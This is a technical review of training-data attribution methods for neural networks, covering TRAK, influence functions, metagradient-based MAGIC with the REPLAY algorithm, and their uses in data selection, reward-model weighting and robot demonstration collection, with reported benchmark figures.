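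Influence functions had an LDS of 0.037 on CIFAR-10 and 0.114 on QNLI, but this comparison favors TRAK because Park and colleagues applied influence functions only to the last layer of each network. With more layers, the calculation failed to converge or ran out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer as well, its LDS fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Influence functions reached about 0.19 on QNLI in that same comparison. Much of TRAK's advantage therefore comes from making it practical to use every layer and many networks.

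Other experiments on CIFAR-2 showed which parts of the formula matter. Removing $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$, which leaves little more than a comparison of gradients, cut the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056. Removing $Q$ cut it to 0.391. Increasing $k$ improved the scores up to a point and then made them worse. Park and colleagues suspect that a small $k$ keeps the regression from fitting noise, and that past some point this helps more than the more accurate inner products a larger $k$ gives.

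They also found ways to reduce the training TRAK needs. Using 100 checkpoints saved during five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. Stopping training early lowered the LDS more: with a smaller $k$, it was 0.204 after five passes through the data and 0.308 after 25.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Despite its modest LDS, TRAK with 100 models was about as good as datamodels with 50,000 at finding small groups of CIFAR-10 training images whose removal flips a prediction.

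TRAK also worked on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Park and colleagues trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and chose 100 image-caption pairs that were not in the training set. For each pair, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. The similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average, on a scale adjusted for the usual spread of similarities. It fell by 0.11 when they instead removed the 400 examples closest to the pair in CLIP's own representation, and by 0.04 when they removed those chosen by TracIn, the simpler gradient method.

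One of the test photographs showed giraffes, with a caption that began "a couple of animals". The closest training examples according to CLIP all showed giraffes. TRAK's top examples had captions with the phrase "a couple of animals", and some showed no giraffes. The test caption didn't mention giraffes, so it makes sense that the model learned the match partly from the wording.

### Stating a fact and causing a model to learn it

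More surprisingly, TRAK did worse in a language-model test than BM25, a standard text-search method that matches words and doesn't use the model. Park and colleagues ran the test, a benchmark called FTRACE-TREX, on mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters. The benchmark fine-tunes a model on short encyclopedia texts labelled with the facts they state. For each fact the model learns, an attribution method must rank the texts that state it above about 300 others. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the highest-ranked correct text, so a method gets 0.5 if that text is always second. BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

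They then tested 50 facts that the original model had learned from the benchmark's texts, by removing texts and fine-tuning again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% after removing the texts TRAK ranked highest, by 12% after removing every labelled source, and by 10% after removing BM25's choices. (A chart in the conference paper by Park and colleagues gives 16.5% for the labelled sources and 12% for BM25.) TRAK's group contained 17,914 texts, BM25's contained 18,146, and there were only 10,780 labelled sources. Group size alone cannot explain the difference, because removing BM25's slightly larger group had far less effect than removing TRAK's.

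A text can state a fact without being the reason a model learned it. The model might combine one text that places the largest pyramid in Giza with another that places Giza in Egypt, or learn from a sentence about Bulgarians that people from Korea are Koreans. Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong or missing. Whether TRAK's low ranking score is a fault of the benchmark, as Park and colleagues conclude, depends on the purpose. BM25 is better for finding a source that supports a claim, and TRAK for finding texts that changed the model. Even TRAK found only part of the cause, because the retrained models still got about two-thirds of the facts right.

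Sources in such benchmarks often share words with the fact they support, a weakness that Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) addressed in *DATE-LM*. They replaced names in the training texts with related but incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words was no longer enough to find the sources. They did not test TRAK. The closest method they tested was LESS, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups with TRAK because both use projected gradients. On the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B, LESS ranked 57% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 24% for BM25. On an eight-billion-parameter model, LESS found 49%, while the simpler method of comparing the model's internal representations of the texts found 63%.

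No attribution method was best at every task, and LESS did worse on the practical ones. When Jiao and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning data for an eight-billion-parameter model, the model scored no better on three tests than with randomly chosen data, though LESS took about 11 times as much computation. LESS was also poor at finding unsafe training examples when the data included harmless refusals of unsafe requests, apparently because the refusals look like the unsafe examples. Classifiers built to detect unsafe text did much better.

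These results provide little evidence about how accurately TRAK predicts counterfactuals. LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity and has no equivalent of $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$, the part whose removal hurts TRAK most. Jiao and colleagues also chose not to use the LDS because it requires retraining hundreds of models, which is impractical for large language models.

### What the theory says about TRAK's errors

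TRAK can find influential examples while predicting only moderately well how models trained on new subsets will behave. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, a theoretical analysis by Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), helps explain why. They compared TRAK with the true effect of deleting one training example and retraining, in two extreme cases. In the strong case, the test example is identical to the deleted one, and in the weak case, it is unrelated to the training data.

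Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of parameters and $B$ the length of the vector of true parameters, which they expect to be much larger than 1. Ignoring small factors, the true influence is about $B^2/n$ in the strong case and at most about $B/n$ in the weak case. The three approximations affect these quantities differently:

- **Linearization** can cause an error as large as the influence itself, in both cases. The scores may be badly wrong, but strong influences stay larger than weak ones.
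- **The one-step Newton formula** adds a much smaller error, which becomes negligible as $n$ grows.
- **Random projection** to $k$ dimensions shrinks strong influences by a factor of about $k/d$ and weak ones by only $\sqrt{k/d}$. Projecting to a quarter of the dimensions therefore cuts strong influences to about a quarter and weak ones to about half, which halves the gap between them.

To distinguish the two cases, $k$ must be much larger than $d/B^2$, even though random projection is guaranteed to approximately preserve inner products. As *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (2026) points out, influence also depends on the inverse of a matrix, and approximately correct inner products do not ensure a correct result after inversion.

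Tong and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data with three classes and a model with 200 parameters. They divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. A ratio above 1 means nearly all the strong influences are larger than nearly all the weak ones.

| Quantity | Separation ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| After linearization | 1.49 |
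| After the one-step Newton formula | 1.49 |
| TRAK with 75% of the dimensions | 1.42 |
| TRAK with 50% | 1.11 |
| TRAK with 25% | 0.89 |
| TRAK with 10% | 0.42 |

Linearization made the influences in the strong case 1.6 to 1.8 times too large but preserved most of the separation between the groups. With a quarter of the dimensions, the groups overlapped, and with a tenth, they overlapped severely.

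This fits Park and colleagues' results. Removing the highest-scoring examples works if TRAK separates strong influences from weak ones. A high LDS is harder to achieve because errors in thousands of weak scores add up.

The percentages from the simulation don't carry over directly to real networks. For mT5-small, TRAK kept one dimension for every 75,000 parameters and still found texts whose removal mattered. The minimum $k$ depends on $B$ as well as $d$. Tong and colleagues show that averaging complete scores from $M$ independent models lets each model use about $1/M$ as many projection dimensions. TRAK instead averages $Q$ separately, which can leave a lasting error in the size of the scores but should not erase the gap between strong and weak influences.

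Their main theorems also assume fewer parameters than training examples and a loss with a single, well-defined minimum. mT5-small does not meet the first assumption, since it had 300 million parameters and about 1.56 million training texts. An appendix outlines, without a full proof, how a penalty on large parameters might extend the analysis to such models. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed patterns similar to those in the simulation, but the theory does not explain why TRAK's LDS eventually fell as Park and colleagues increased $k$.

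## Evidence from differentiating through training: Engstrom's later work

TRAK scores can also help developers choose training data. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024), short for "dataset selection with datamodels", used them to pick text for training language models from scratch.

### Choosing data with small models

The candidates were about 217 million passages from C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers computed scores from four models with 125 million parameters each, using a version of TRAK adapted to language models. Each score estimated how a passage would affect the loss on a target task. Because the scores add up, the best selection is the passages with the lowest average scores.

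Developers usually filter web text by keeping whatever resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Engstrom and colleagues tested two such filters on 15 benchmarks, and neither did better than random selection. DsDm instead selected text to improve performance on three tasks: completing passages, answering questions about a text and answering trivia questions. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on its selection matched, on average, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with twice the compute on randomly selected text. The selected passages often looked worse to a human reader, and those chosen for the question-answering task included a garbled advertisement for leather sofas.

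Results on individual benchmarks differed widely from the average. Accuracy on NewsQA, which asks questions about news articles, rose from 7.5% with random text to 15.6% with DsDm. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 42.3%, while the model with twice the compute scored 50.1%. DsDm helped most on benchmarks that resembled its target tasks.

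Using small models to choose data for a larger one works only if data affects both in similar ways. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this by training language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. The datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for the largest model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than guessing. With the 40-million-parameter model, which used 1/370 of the largest model's compute, the agreement stayed strong on four of six test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering sets.

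Comparing ten whole datasets is a coarse test, because they differ from one another much more than two random subsets of the same data would. Khaddaj and colleagues also ran a finer test on image classifiers, using TRAK scores from small networks to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. Scores from the small networks were nearly as good as scores from the large one, but neither gave accurate predictions. When the researchers used DsDm to choose training data for language models, the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large model's compute.

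### Metagradients

A metagradient measures each training example's effect on the final output by differentiating through the training run. Each example gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, so a weight of 1 is normal training and a weight of 0 removes the example. If everything else about training stays fixed, the final output is a function of the weights, $f(w)$, and the metagradient is the derivative of $f$, with one entry per training example.

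Take a model with a single parameter, which is also its output. It starts at 0 and trains for two steps, first on example A, whose value is 1, and then on example B, whose value is 3. Each step moves the parameter halfway towards the example, so it goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.75. With weights, each step covers a fraction $w/2$ of the distance, and the final output is

$$f(w_A,w_B)=0.5\,w_A+1.5\,w_B-0.25\,w_A w_B .$$

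When both weights are 1, the derivatives are 0.25 for A and 1.25 for B.

### REPLAY: saving memory by repeating training

A real training run has no such short formula, but it is still a sequence of differentiable operations. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in neural networks, stores the intermediate results of a calculation and then works backwards through them. Applied directly to a whole training run, it would have to store the results of every operation in every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that this would take terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits.

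It takes less memory to save only the training state after each step, meaning the parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps. If step $t$ turns state $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, the backward pass uses two formulas:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t},\qquad \nabla_w f=\sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w}.$$

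The first carries the output's sensitivity back one step at a time, and the second adds up the effect of the weights at each step. Both need the saved states in reverse order, and for a model with a billion parameters each state takes up gigabytes.

REPLAY, an algorithm developed by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps. REPLAY first saves every hundredth state. It then repeats the last 100 steps, saving every tenth state, and repeats the last ten of those steps, saving every state. After working backwards through these ten steps, it deletes their states and moves on to the previous ten. It never stores more than about 30 states at once, and its total computation equals about four training runs. In general, with $T$ steps and $k$ segments at each level, storage grows with $k\log_k T$ and the number of runs is $1+\log_k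 T$.

The repeated steps must reproduce the original states exactly, so the order of the data and all other sources of randomness have to stay fixed.

### Why training has to be metasmooth

Engstrom and colleagues found that even exact metagradients of standard training runs were often infinite or unhelpful, because a tiny change to the data could change them completely. They call training metasmooth if small changes to its inputs change the metagradient only slightly.

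To measure this, they train the model three times: on the original data, with a small change to the data, and with twice that change. They check whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, giving more weight to parameters that move further. The score is 1 if all parameters keep the same direction and −1 if they all reverse.

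For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the score improved with wider networks, smaller final outputs and normalization layers placed before the activation functions instead of after. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Finding suitable changes for a new model can still take a lot of trial and error.

With smoother training, the researchers could use metagradients to improve a dataset over several rounds, adding copies of helpful examples and dropping harmful ones. They applied this method to instruction data for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model. The resulting model scored 42.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 41.2% when trained on all the data and 41.8% when trained on data chosen by LESS.

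### MAGIC

MAGIC uses REPLAY to compute the metagradient of one output, then predicts the result of removing any set of examples $S$ by subtracting their entries:

$$\hat f = f(\mathbf{1})-\sum_{i\in S}\left[\nabla_w f(\mathbf{1})\right]_i .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ means that every example has a weight of 1. A single metagradient covers every possible removal, because only the sum changes.

In the two-step example, MAGIC predicts that the output will fall from 1.75 to 1.5 without A and to 0.5 without B. Both predictions are exact. With both examples removed, it predicts 0.25, but the true output is 0, because the calculation ignores the interaction term $-0.25\,w_A w_B$.

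The metagradient is an influence function, but it does not rely on Koh and Liang's assumption that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC differentiates through the training steps themselves, so it needs no inverse Hessian and accounts for the optimizer, the data order and when training stopped.

This can even reverse the sign of the answer. The loss in the example has its minimum at 2, the average of A and B. Koh and Liang's formula, applied at that minimum, predicts that removing A will raise the output by 0.5, because A pulls the average down. In the real run, which started at 0 and stopped early, removing A lowers the output by 0.25.

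### How well MAGIC predicted retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples and retraining with the same seed and data order. They compared it with TRAK and with EK-FAC, an influence-function method that uses a structured approximation of the Hessian. The table gives the LDS after removing 1% of the data.

| Model and task | Training examples | Test examples | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
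|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.25 at best |
| GPT-2 (125 million parameters), fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 4,608 | 50 | close to 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | about 270,000 | 32 | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's LDS fell as the researchers removed more of the training data, up to 20%, which is expected of a method that ignores interactions between training examples.

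Part of MAGIC's advantage is that this test concerns what would have happened in one particular training run, whereas datamodels and TRAK average over random seeds. Fixing the seed also removes a source of noise from the LDS. Ilyas and Engstrom consider single runs harder to predict, because averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would also perfectly predict the average. But each extra seed needs its own training run and metagradient.

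Each output also needs a separate metagradient, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. MAGIC was far faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single CIFAR-10 test image. For all 10,000 test images, it would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, while TRAK and EK-FAC would need barely more than they do for one image.

The tests removed examples at random, so they give little evidence about removing many closely related ones, such as all of one artist's work. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) raises this objection to all methods that add up individual effects, and points out that more computation cannot reduce the error from ignoring interactions. Gunn's alternative stores random summaries of higher-order derivatives, which include interactions like the one between A and B. In theory, the error can be as small as the user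 wants if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, but halving it roughly quadruples the computation. So far, the evidence that these terms shrink fast enough in real training comes from a few experiments on a very small language model.

### Longer runs and different seeds

Both language models in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests had already been pretrained, which tends to make training smoother. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, the running metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step of the backward pass. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, and almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the metagradient's size kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another, neither clearly better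 than chance. Another possible fix, stronger damping in the optimizer, stopped the model from learning the arithmetic task at all.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, trained for 100 more steps from each and scored only the data used in those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 for three checkpoints and at least 0.86 for the fourth. This fits with *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which does not analyse MAGIC but identifies the learning rate and the length of training as the main sources of one type of error in related methods.

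Even accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new rankings of the same blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old ones (between −0.01 and 0.09). Getting a stable ranking by averaging over seeds might therefore take many runs. Across these changes, however, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. In a separate experiment, the model solved none of 200 test problems after the worked examples were removed, compared with 148 after the same amount of random data was removed. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have taught the model the format as well as the arithmetic.

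### Scoring many outputs at once

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which Ilyas co-authored, reduces the number of metagradients needed for many outputs. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, REPLAY can start from a weighted mixture of 500 outputs and return the same mixture of their 500 metagradients. The method then combines the results of 50 such runs to approximate each output's scores. It finds the right combination with an extra forward pass per run, a step that Chen and colleagues take from Gunn.

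They developed two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE chooses mixtures to recover the scores, so outputs with large scores matter most. SPELL chooses them to maximize the LDS, which counts every output equally. The table shows the LDS for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data, including for random mixtures.

| Task | REPLAY runs | SPELL | MAGE | Random mixtures | Full MAGIC (500 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
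| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Short stories, GPT-2-style model | 50 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.995 |
| Short stories, GPT-2-style model | 100 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.995 |

SPELL makes better use of a limited number of REPLAY runs, but with a tenth as many runs, its LDS is still less than half of MAGIC's. Chen and colleagues compared it only with other ways of using the same number of runs, so it remains unclear whether it would beat TRAK with equal compute.

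### Learning how much each example should count

Metagradients can also guide the choice of weights for training data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026), which Ilyas also co-authored, does this for reward models, which score chatbot responses according to human preferences. The researchers trained on about 155,000 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They used metagradients to find which weights to raise or lower to reduce the loss on a smaller, more reliable set of science, mathematics and coding preferences.

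On separate test data, the learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. Keeping only the examples with the highest TRAK scores gave a loss of 0.619 at best. Adding a larger set of AI-generated preferences to the human ones helped with learned weights but not with equal weights.

Driss and colleagues often differentiated through segments of training instead of the whole run to save computation. They also learned a rule that weights examples based on their text, so the rule can also weight examples that were not in the original data. Weights learned with a model of 0.5 billion parameters improved models of up to 7 billion parameters, without metagradients at the larger sizes.

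### Robot demonstrations

Robots can learn tasks by imitating demonstrations, but testing a robot after every change to its training data would take far too long. *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025), which Engstrom co-authored, instead measures how well the trained model predicts the actions in a few demonstrations of the target task. This measure is differentiable, so DataMIL can use metagradients to choose data from existing collections. In one simulated task, data chosen this way led to slightly fewer successes than data chosen by running the robot, but choosing it was much faster. Both selections did far better than training on all the data.

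*GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen et al., 2026) uses MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect next. An AI model that handles images and text suggests tasks, people record a few demonstrations of each, and MAGIC estimates which tasks help most with the target task. People then record more demonstrations of those tasks, and the process repeats. On four real-world target tasks, GUILD improved average performance by about 25% over collecting the same number of demonstrations spread evenly across the suggested tasks. It also did better on average than plans by two robotics experts. Each target task had only 20 trials, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.
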